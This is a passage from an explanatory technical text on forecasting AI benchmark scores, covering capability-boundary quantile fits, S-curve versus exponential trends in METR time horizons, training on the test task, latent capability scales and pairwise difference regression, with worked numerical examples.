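Fitting only the record-holders can also mislead a forecaster because records depend partly on how many models developers release. Suppose models trained with the same compute have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 models will score about 8 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 12.5 points. Releasing 100 models instead of 10 would therefore raise the record by nearly 5 points with no improvement in methods.

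A high quantile avoids most of this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a curve, which they call a capability boundary, for the score that 98% of models with a given training compute do not exceed. It has the same formula as the S-curve above, with the floor and the ceiling also estimated from the data. They fit it by minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes each model by 0.98 per unit of distance if it is above the curve and 0.02 if it is below. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models are above the curve. Training compute here includes only the base model's initial training, but the scores come from the many versions that developers made from it by post-training.

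The data cover about 5,000 models with existing leaderboard results and 2,400 more that the researchers tested themselves. At 10²⁴ operations, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the leaderboard models into four release periods, the last three each three months long, and compared each period's boundary with the next period's models. If the boundary holds, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected scored above the boundary in the earliest test.

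Those 2 points are a share of models, not a distance in score. A shortfall of 2 points means that 4% of new models beat the boundary instead of 2%. If the boundary is too high, the error cannot exceed 2 points, because at most 100% of models can lie below it, so even a boundary set far too high would pass this check. The pinball loss accounts for distance, and it was also stable on the same four benchmarks.

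To avoid extrapolation, Zhang, Jin and colleagues scored only new models whose compute lay within the range of the earlier ones. The result is evidence that a curve fitted in one quarter still applies to models of the same compute in the next, but a forecaster who extends it to higher compute has to assume that its shape continues. The 2,400 additional models, with release dates up to March 2026, allow a check over a longer period. The old boundary stayed above the best of them on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had moved up mostly at the high-compute end.

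A second formula estimates the boundary from the number of parameters and the date. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. This large rise is compatible with a stable MMLU-Pro boundary for a given amount of compute, because a recent 13-billion-parameter model has usually trained on more text than an old one and so has used more compute.

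### One set of scores, two ceilings

The curve's ceiling matters most beyond the measured range, and the measured scores are often not enough to estimate it. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for every benchmark scored as a percentage. But if the answer key were wrong for a fifth of a benchmark's questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80%.

The three invented models score 30%, 45% and 60%, which is compatible with both ceilings. For the lower ceiling of 80%, the forecaster divides each score by 0.8, fits a straight line on the logit scale, converts the fitted values back from logits and multiplies them by 0.8.

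| Compute | Measured score | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 30% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 45% | 44.7% | 45.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 60% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| 10²⁶ | | 73.9% | 69.5% |
| 10²⁷ | | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| 10²⁸ | | 90.8% | 77.7% |

Both curves come within one point of every measured score, but they differ by 13 points at 10²⁸ operations. Testing a model at 10²⁶ operations would do little to show which curve is more accurate, because the curves are only 4.4 points apart there and the sampling error on a 100-question benchmark is about 4.5 points.

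The choice of ceiling also moves the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and growth begins to slow. An S-curve always has its inflection point halfway between floor and ceiling, so any claim to have found it in data like these implies a claim about the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the inflection point is at a score of 50%, which the curve reaches at 2.2×10²⁴ operations. With a ceiling of 80%, it is at a score of 40%, which the curve reaches at 4.5×10²³ operations, about a fifth as much compute.

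### Exponential growth or the lower part of an S-curve

Forecasters have had this argument about the lengths of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here is the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the estimate comes from about 230 tasks and the formula

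probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability cannot exceed 100%, but h has no upper limit. METR's original study in 2025 found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve, h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), to the horizons h of 15 leading models, where d is the release date and γ is a ceiling on the horizon. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They concluded that the data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

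Far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. If the S-curve has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The two differ by 5% at 5% of the ceiling, by 11% at 10%, and by a factor of two at the inflection point. According to METR (2026), error bars on time horizons have historically extended by about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than individual estimates because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but one new model's score would still rarely be enough to distinguish the two curves before growth had begun to slow.

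The June 2025 date has much weaker support. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error in the horizon's logarithm. An error of 10% is 18 minutes on a three-hour horizon and 6 seconds on a one-minute horizon, so after squaring, the error on the three-hour horizon counts 32,400 times as much. A few recent models therefore determine the shape of the S-curve. The S-curve's error on this measure was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to that measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that they had no held-out data.

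They also propose a formula in which the horizon is the product of two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. With an S-curve for each part, the base model's inflection point falls in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. This version had an error of 204, compared with 2,875 when both parts were exponentials. These errors do not rank the shapes fairly, so the difference is not strong evidence against exponential growth. METR's exponential is a special case of the exponential version, in which reasoning adds nothing, yet its error was only 340. A more flexible formula can do worse than its own special case only if it was fitted to something other than the error being compared, and this one was fitted to success on individual tasks.

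Later results also count against the simple S-curve. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares it to repeated official forecasts that solar power was about to level off, and points to the next AI model released after the analysis. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in Ge and colleagues' data. Their curve has its inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the Opus 4.6 estimate would fit under the ceiling only if the best models had already reached about six hours by then. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, released after that date, was below five hours.

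This comparison is rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime and Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the new set could measure. When METR tried other reasonable curves for the success rate, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fitted best. Errors in estimated task lengths could plausibly lower the top horizons by about another 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The newest models' horizons are the least certain, but they matter most for detecting a bend in the trend.

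An S-curve with a higher ceiling would still fit the new point. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four growth patterns to METR's newer data and found that all four fit about equally well. Steady exponential growth would reach a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028. Two accelerating patterns would reach it in November 2027 and January 2028, and a saturating one would almost never reach it. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 should count against some of these patterns. The author refitted all four to the full data, and they still fit about equally well, though none properly captured a visible bend around mid-2024.

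If the data cannot determine the curve's shape, a forecaster needs another reason to expect a bend at a particular time. Ge and colleagues argue that growth from reasoning will run out and that only a new breakthrough could replace it. Astral Codex Ten replies that the airspeed record kept rising through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, before it stopped. In both accounts, the trend depends on whether another technology arrives in time, but they differ on how likely that is.

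Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about the process. The rule is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the median is seven more years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The post's version of the rule counts from the last change in the trend, and if that was the bend of mid-2024, the median is about two more years and the chance of a change within two years is about 50%.

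### Unequal preparation for the test

A curve fitted across many developers' models also assumes that a score means the same thing for every model. Developers increasingly train their models using what they know about popular benchmarks, for example by including practice questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It raises the score by more than it raises general capability, though it differs from cheating because the developer does not train on the actual test questions.

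Newer models seem to score higher on MMLU than older ones for the same amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training on similar questions before testing it, which removes most of the advantage of having trained on such questions earlier. After this, old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and accuracy. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller scale, and most of the sudden jumps in ability disappeared. Some of the apparent improvement in compute efficiency on a trend curve may therefore come from earlier training on questions like those in the test.

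Suppose that in the running example only the developer of the 10²⁵ model used practice questions, and that the model would have scored 50% without them. The logit line through 30%, 45% and 50% predicts 79% at 10²⁸ operations, compared with 91% for the line through the published scores. The one-time gain of 10 points for one model makes the line steeper, and extending that line amounts to assuming that the gain will repeat with every tenfold increase in compute. If the target model is also trained on practice questions, its score may exceed 79%, but only by the amount that practice adds at that level.

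Giving every model equal practice requires training them all, which outsiders often cannot do with the leading commercial models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried a check that needs only scores. They compared results on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems published in February 2025, with results on an older mathematics benchmark, and looked for an extra gain on AIME among models released after its publication. Across 90 models they found a small gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mild evidence against leaked questions, but the check would not detect training for competition mathematics in general, because that would raise both scores.

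Time horizons have a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from roughly one to four hours, where much of the progress in 2025 took place, and that most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, which developers could train their models for. METR also recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, which models might have been trained on. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, because nearly all of it came from removing five research-engineering problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

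The software around a model can matter as much as its training. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, using a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on the same model reached 62.2%. They therefore fitted one curve to results from their own simple set-up and another that included the best public results. The first curve predicted a score of 54% for the start of 2026, and the second predicted 87%.

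## Placing models and benchmarks on a common capability scale

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They predicted a general capability score from a release date, then a benchmark score from the capability score. Such a capability score is latent, meaning it can't be measured directly, so forecasters have to infer it from results on many tests. It is useful above the range of any single benchmark because easy tests separate weak models from each other and hard tests separate strong ones. If some models in between have results on both, forecasters can put all the models on one scale, including a new model that gets nearly everything right on the older tests.

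### Principal components of a table of scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first has a positive weight on every benchmark, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, to 0.55 for GSM8K, so it works as a general average. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

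A model's three component values, S₁, S₂ and S₃, then take the place of compute in an S-curve for some other task:

score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

The forecaster fits the weights w and the constant c separately for each task. Ruan and colleagues call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of new training runs. In a second relation, the first component, S₁, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family, meaning models of different sizes trained on the same recipe. The slope differed a lot between families. Ten times the compute raised S₁ by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT. A single curve from compute to score, fitted across all families, does not account for this difference.

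Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10²² operations and predicting the scores of the other 30. Earlier researchers had called the four tasks in the table below emergent because models seemed to jump unpredictably from chance level to competence. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and left GSM8K out of the components, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

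| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and compared them four months later with 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still predicted well. In a separate test, they held out GPT-4 and predicted its score on AgentBoard, a set of tasks that require many actions in a row. All the models in the fit scored at least 10 points lower than GPT-4, and the prediction was off by 6 points.

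This is good evidence that results on a hard task can be predicted from results on easier ones. But in all of these tests, the target model already existed and had scores on the ordinary benchmarks. For an untrained model, a forecaster would first have to predict the model's components from planned compute, using the line for its model family, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the predicted score.

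The components also have a maximum, because each is a weighted sum of percentages. The first one cannot rise any further once a model scores 100% on all eight benchmarks, and it must stop rising linearly with the logarithm of compute well before that. Adding harder benchmarks fixes this, but the method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and few old models have results on new tests. Forecasters then have to estimate the missing scores.

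### One curve for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index works with an incomplete table. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who give each benchmark its own S-curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as capability passes D. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions and high if the questions are about equally hard. For ARC-AGI, the expected scores at index values of 140 and 150 imply a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of about 0.2 per index point.

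Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. So they fixed the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores.

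An invented example shows how the linking works. The easy test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, which fixes the scale. The hard test's difficulty and slope and the capabilities of all four models are unknown.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| A | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| X (new) | not taken | 73% | 3 |

1. On the easy test, a model's capability is simply its score on the logit scale. This gives −1 for W, 1 for A and 2 for B.
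2. On the hard test, A and B have logits of −2.9 and −1.0. One unit of capability therefore adds about 2 to the logit, so the slope is about 2. A score of 50%, which has a logit of 0, lies half a unit above B, so the difficulty is about 2.5.
3. X has a logit of 1.0 on the hard test. With a slope of 2, that is half a unit above the difficulty, so its capability is 3.

W and X have no test in common, but they are four units apart on the scale. The formula can now also predict unmeasured scores, such as 95% for X on the easy test. That test would have estimated X's capability less precisely than the hard test. With 100 questions, its sampling error would be about 2 points, and scores of 93% to 97% correspond to capabilities from 2.6 to 3.5. The same calculation for the hard test gives a range of 2.9 to 3.1.

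The link between the tests depends entirely on A and B, the two models that took both. If A had scored 7% on the hard test instead of 5%, a difference within the sampling error for 100 questions, the estimate for X would have been 3.25. Real fits are less sensitive to such errors because they have many linking models.

To predict a future, stronger model's benchmark score, the forecaster extends the trend in capability and puts the result into the formula. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. As a check, they extended the trend as of the start of September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a hard date, just before the first reasoning models. Because the check compares estimated capabilities with each other, it doesn't measure the error in benchmark points.

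They compared predicted and actual scores on each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the predictions came from a model fitted to those same scores. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) avoids this circularity by leaving out the benchmark under study when it calculates capability scores. A proper test of forecasting would also have to leave out the stronger models.

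### Ranges around the prediction

The curves of Ruan and colleagues give a single predicted score, with nothing to show how far off it might be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, produce a range. They assume four latent skills, which correspond roughly to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill has a formula:

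skill = family effect + β₁ ln(parameters) + β₂ ln(training tokens) + β₃ ln(parameters) × ln(training tokens)

The family effect describes how well a training recipe turns parameters and training text into skill, and the β values are the same for all families. A weighted sum of the four skills then goes through an S-curve whose floor is the score from guessing. The fit used 285 models from 170 families, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Mathematics depended more on the amount of training text and common sense more on the number of parameters, a difference that would be lost in a single capability number.

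To get a 95% prediction interval for an untested model, they repeat three random draws many times and keep the middle 95% of the resulting scores:

1. They draw values for the formula's constants from the range that the fit allows.
2. They draw a family effect that is compatible with the scores of the family's smaller models.
3. They draw a score from the spread that the benchmark shows among models with the same skills.

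The test used ten models withheld from the fit, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B. The fit included smaller versions of each. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but they were wide on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, because scores on those benchmarks did not rise consistently with model size. The third draw contributed most of the width.

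An interval is more useful than a single number, and calculating it requires no results from the target model. But a few of the withheld models had only 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, so they were larger than their tested relatives but not stronger than every model in the data. The intervals also depend on the formula being right, and they don't account for a curve that bends above the measured range or a training recipe that changes between the small models and the large one. If a developer starts a new family, there are no smaller relatives to narrow the second draw.

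### Above the hardest informative test

Suppose a model stronger than X answers all 100 questions on the hard test correctly and nobody has a harder test. A model with a capability of 4.25 would have about a 5% chance of doing this, and a more capable model would have a higher chance. The score therefore suggests that the model's capability is at least about 4.2, but it sets no upper limit.

A fitting program has to report a number anyway. Since 100% has no finite logit, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar capability scale to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, first lowers such scores to 99.9%. In the example, that puts the model at 6.0. Lowering the score to 99% would put it at 4.8. If the model has no other informative result, this gap of more than a unit, or about two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, comes entirely from the choice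 of replacement. (The comparison treats the example's unit as equal to theirs, since both set an easy test to difficulty 0 and slope 1.)

Errors in the answer key also affect the highest score a model can achieve. Epoch AI rescales benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes about 70%. For a model scoring near the maximum, a small mistake in the estimated error rate would greatly change its estimated capability.

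The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale, because few models do well on them and nearly all their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict scores on them that are too low for the next generation of models.

Even with good data, the distances on the scale depend on the curve that the forecaster assumes. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted hidden scores as well as the S-curve did, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. But the two shapes give different distances between strong models. If three models score 73%, 88% and 97% on the same test, the step from the second to the third is 1.5 times as large as the step from the first to the second on the S-curve,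 but only 0.6 times as large on the straight line. A forecaster who extends a trend through these three models will get a rising rate of progress with the S-curve and a falling rate with the straight line, and the R² values are too close to justify preferring either.

### Equal steps on the index and equal steps in ability

A gain from 130 to 140 on the index need not be the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150. The numbers come from a fit to test scores, and the scores don't determine the spacing. To see this, replace every capability C by a new number K = e^C, and write the formula as

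score = σ(α(ln K − D))

All predicted scores stay the same. But models A, B and X, which were one unit apart at 1, 2 and 3, are now at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second step is almost three times the first. No benchmark result can show which spacing is "true". Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

Relating the scale's units to the odds of success or to task length makes them easier to interpret. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts the index so that a gain of ten points, or one logit, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Ho and colleagues related their scale to METR's time horizons and found that each unit multiplied the horizon by about 40, with an R² of 0.85. If that relation holds, steady growth on their scale means exponential growth in task length. Neither conversion shows that equal steps on the scale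 are equal amounts of ability.

This objection matters less for predicting scores than it seems. The forecaster uses capability only as an intermediate step, and if the scale is stretched, the fitted curves stretch with it. Similarly, someone could still use a thermometer with uneven markings to predict when water will boil, if they had recorded the marking at which it boiled before.

That reply applies to converting capability into a score, but not to extending a trend. Suppose A, B and X were the best models in three successive years. Extending a straight line in C puts next year's best model at 4, which means 95% on the hard test. Repeating the last step of 12.7 in K puts it at 32.8, which converts back to a C of 3.5 and a score of 88%. Both forecasts use the same past scores. The only reason to prefer one scale is that trends on it have stayed straight when new models arrived, so checks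 like the one from September 2024 matter more than the meaning of the unit.

### Whether one number is enough

The index also assumes that a model that is better at one task is better at all tasks, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Their formula underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They suggest that for benchmarks like these, it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores.

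Tests outside the index give mixed results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) measures how well models forecast events in a simulated world. Across 31 models, its results had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the index at the forecast horizon where the correlation was strongest, so the index ranks models roughly correctly on a test that was not used to build it. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that models higher on the index did worse on some other measures of forecasting skill, and that the pattern also held within a set of ten OpenAI models. An S-curve with a positive slope cannot describe such a task, and extending it upwards would predict improvement where performance declines. Safety test results do not reduce to one number either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: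 how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Two standard checks are that scores should agree across tests of the same ability and differ across tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 benchmarks. The second check is hard to pass when large models do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested 4,395 models on 19 varied reasoning tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after subtracting the effect of model size.

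Kearns argues that the first principal component is largely a proxy for model size. In his data, the component explained at least 73% of the variation in scores, and size typically accounted for about half of the variation in the component. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. To test it, he hid one task at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the hidden task's scores using the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for his statistical model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

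The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The much larger gap between them and size alone is more informative for a forecaster. Even if the first component partly measures size, the components together contain a good deal of information that size does not, and that information carries over to stronger models.

A further set of doubts concerns item response theory, from which the index takes its formula. The theory comes from educational testing and describes single questions instead of whole benchmarks:

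probability of a correct answer = g + (1 − g)σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty, a its slope, usually called discrimination, and g the chance of guessing right. Modeling single questions avoids an oddity of the index, where splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, but it adds assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) names two: performance must depend mainly on one ability, and answers must be independent once that ability is fixed. According to the paper, the second is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. If five questions concern the same computer program, for instance, a model that misreads the program may fail all five, and the fit will count one mistake as five independent pieces of evidence.

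There are also far fewer AI models than students who sit an exam. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points to simulations with few models, many questions and unevenly distributed abilities, and concludes that users should check whether their procedure recovers known question parameters under those conditions.

Some parameters are estimated more reliably than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for translated versions of the same benchmark and found that difficulty agreed best across languages and discrimination (the slope) worst. The simplest version of the theory, which estimates only difficulty, was the most reliable. If the same holds for stronger models, this is a problem for extrapolation, because the formula multiplies the slope by the distance between ability and difficulty. An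 error in the slope therefore has little effect when a model's ability is close to a question's difficulty, and a larger effect the further apart they are.

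## Regression on the differences between pairs of models

A common capability scale requires results on several benchmarks. A forecaster with results on only one benchmark can instead predict the gap between the target model's score and the score of a model already measured. This gap may be within the range of gaps already observed even when the target's score is above all measured scores. In the running example, a score of 75% at 10²⁶ operations would be a new high, but it is 15 points above the 10²⁵ model's score, and the data already contain two gaps of that size.

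### From pairs to a prediction

Two groups developed this idea independently. Tynes, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Difference Regression*, applied it to chemistry, mostly with random forests. Wetzel, Ryczko and colleagues (2020), in *Twin Neural Network Regression*, used a neural network that takes two cases at once. Applied to AI models, the procedure would be:

1. Pair every measured model with every measured model. With n models, this gives n² ordered pairs, including each model paired with itself.
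2. Describe each pair by its inputs. Tynes and colleagues use the inputs of both members and the difference between them. The twin network receives only the two sets of inputs and has to work out the difference itself.
3. Train a regression method to predict the score gap, yᵢ − yⱼ, from that description.
4. Pair the target model with every measured model. Each measured model now serves as an anchor: the forecaster predicts the target's gap to it and adds the gap to the anchor's known score.
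5. Average the resulting predictions.

The running example has three distinct pairs of models. In two of them, the models are one tenfold step of compute apart and differ by 15 points. In the third, they are two steps apart and differ by 30. A straight line through these gaps rises by 15 points per step. Starting from the 60% anchor, it predicts 75% after one step, 90% after two and an impossible 105% after three. On the logit scale, the gaps are 0.65, 0.61 and 1.25, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.63 per step. From the same anchor, it predicts about 74%, 84% and 91%.

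These are the same figures that the ordinary straight lines gave at the start, when nobody had formed any pairs.

### Why a straight line gains nothing

With a straight-line predictor, all pairs and all anchors, the method always returns the ordinary least-squares prediction. To see why, suppose the predicted gap is w(xᵢ − xⱼ), where x is the input and w the slope. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ be the part of model i's score that the slope does not explain. The error on a pair is then rᵢ − rⱼ, and the sum of squared errors over all ordered pairs is

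Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² = 2n Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average of the rᵢ. Ordinary least squares fits a + wx to the scores themselves, so its errors are rᵢ − a. For any slope, the best constant a is r̄, which leaves a total squared error of Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)². Except for the factor 2n, this is the same quantity, so both methods choose the same slope. Averaging over the anchors then gives

(1/n) Σⱼ [yⱼ + w(x − xⱼ)] = ȳ + w(x − x̄)

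which is the least-squares line. The same argument works with several inputs, with a separate slope for each.

Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024) prove in *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses* that half the squared error on gaps, averaged over all pairs, equals the variance of a predictor's errors. This holds for any predictor whose predicted gap between two models is the difference between its separate predictions for them. The ordinary mean squared error is that variance plus the square of the average error. Training on gaps therefore ignores any error that is the same for every model, and adding the anchors' scores corrects it afterwards.

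Nonlinear predictors can have the same limitation. Tynes and colleagues call a predictor separable if it predicts the gap between two cases as g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ), as a neural network does when it processes each case separately and then subtracts the outputs. Averaged over all anchors, its prediction is g(x) plus a constant. They conclude that pairing can help such a predictor only by changing how training proceeds, for example by leading the optimizer to a different solution.

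To get a different answer, the forecaster has to leave out some pairs or anchors, weight them unequally, or use a predictor that is not separable. For example, using only the strongest model as an anchor shifts the least-squares prediction by that model's distance from the line. If the model is above the line, the shift improves the prediction when the cause is a better training recipe that the target shares, but worsens it when the model scored high by chance.

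### Pairing within a model family

A more deliberate choice is to pair only models from the same family. In an invented example with two families, ten times as much compute always adds 10 points to a model's score, but family B scores 20 points higher than family A at the same compute.

| Model | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10²² | 20% |
| A2 | 10²³ | 30% |
| B1 | 10²⁴ | 60% |
| B2 | 10²⁵ | 70% |

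The forecaster wants the score of a B model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the pattern continues, it will be 80%.

The line fitted to all the pairs rises by 18 points per tenfold step and predicts 90%. The pairs that mix families make it too steep. For example, A2 and B1 are one step apart and differ by 30 points, but 20 of those points come from family B's better recipe. Models in the same family share a recipe, so its effect cancels when their scores are subtracted. The two within-family pairs give a slope of 10 points per step, which predicts 80% with either B1 or B2 as the anchor.

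The anchors have to come from the target's family too. With the correct slope of 10, A1 and A2 both predict 60%, so averaging over all four anchors would give 70%.

Ordinary regression can produce the same result if it has a separate constant for each family, like the family effects of Cai and colleagues. The two methods match when all families have the same number of models. Otherwise, using all pairs within each family gives large families extra weight, because a family of ten has 45 pairs and a family of two has only one. Dividing each family's total squared error by its number of models removes the difference. Pairing is therefore mainly a convenient way to use family information, especially for a new family with a single measured model. If that model scores 75% at 10²⁵ operations, the slope from families A and B predicts 85% at 10²⁶. If a family has no measured models, the forecaster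 would have to guess its advantage.

Taking differences between models in the same family removes only a constant advantage of that family. If compute improves one family faster than another, as Ruan and colleagues found for Llama 2 and OPT, a slope estimated from one will be wrong for the other. Even within a family, the prediction assumes that gaps between stronger models follow the same pattern as gaps between weaker ones.

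Chemists also use this cancellation of errors. Tynes and colleagues note that two calculations made with the same approximate theory often share much of their error, so their difference can be more accurate than either result. *Computing the relative binding affinity of ligands* describes a network that predicts how strongly molecules bind to a protein, using training pairs drawn from within a single series of related molecules.

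### Trees and twin networks

Differencing changes a decision tree's predictions a great deal. In the running example, a tree trained on scores can't predict above 60%, but a tree trained on gaps can, because it adds the predicted gap to an anchor's score. It still can't predict a gap larger than 30 points, the largest in its data.

Suppose the tree uses only the difference in compute and has a separate group for each difference that occurs in the data. It predicts a gap of 15 points for a tenfold difference and 30 points for a hundredfold or larger difference. The predicted score for the 10²⁶ model is then 60% from the anchor at 10²³ and 75% from the anchors at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

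| Method | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on scores | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tree trained on gaps, average of all anchors | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Tree trained on gaps, strongest anchor only | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Differencing has raised the cap, but not removed it. The limit is now 75% for the average and 90% for the strongest anchor.

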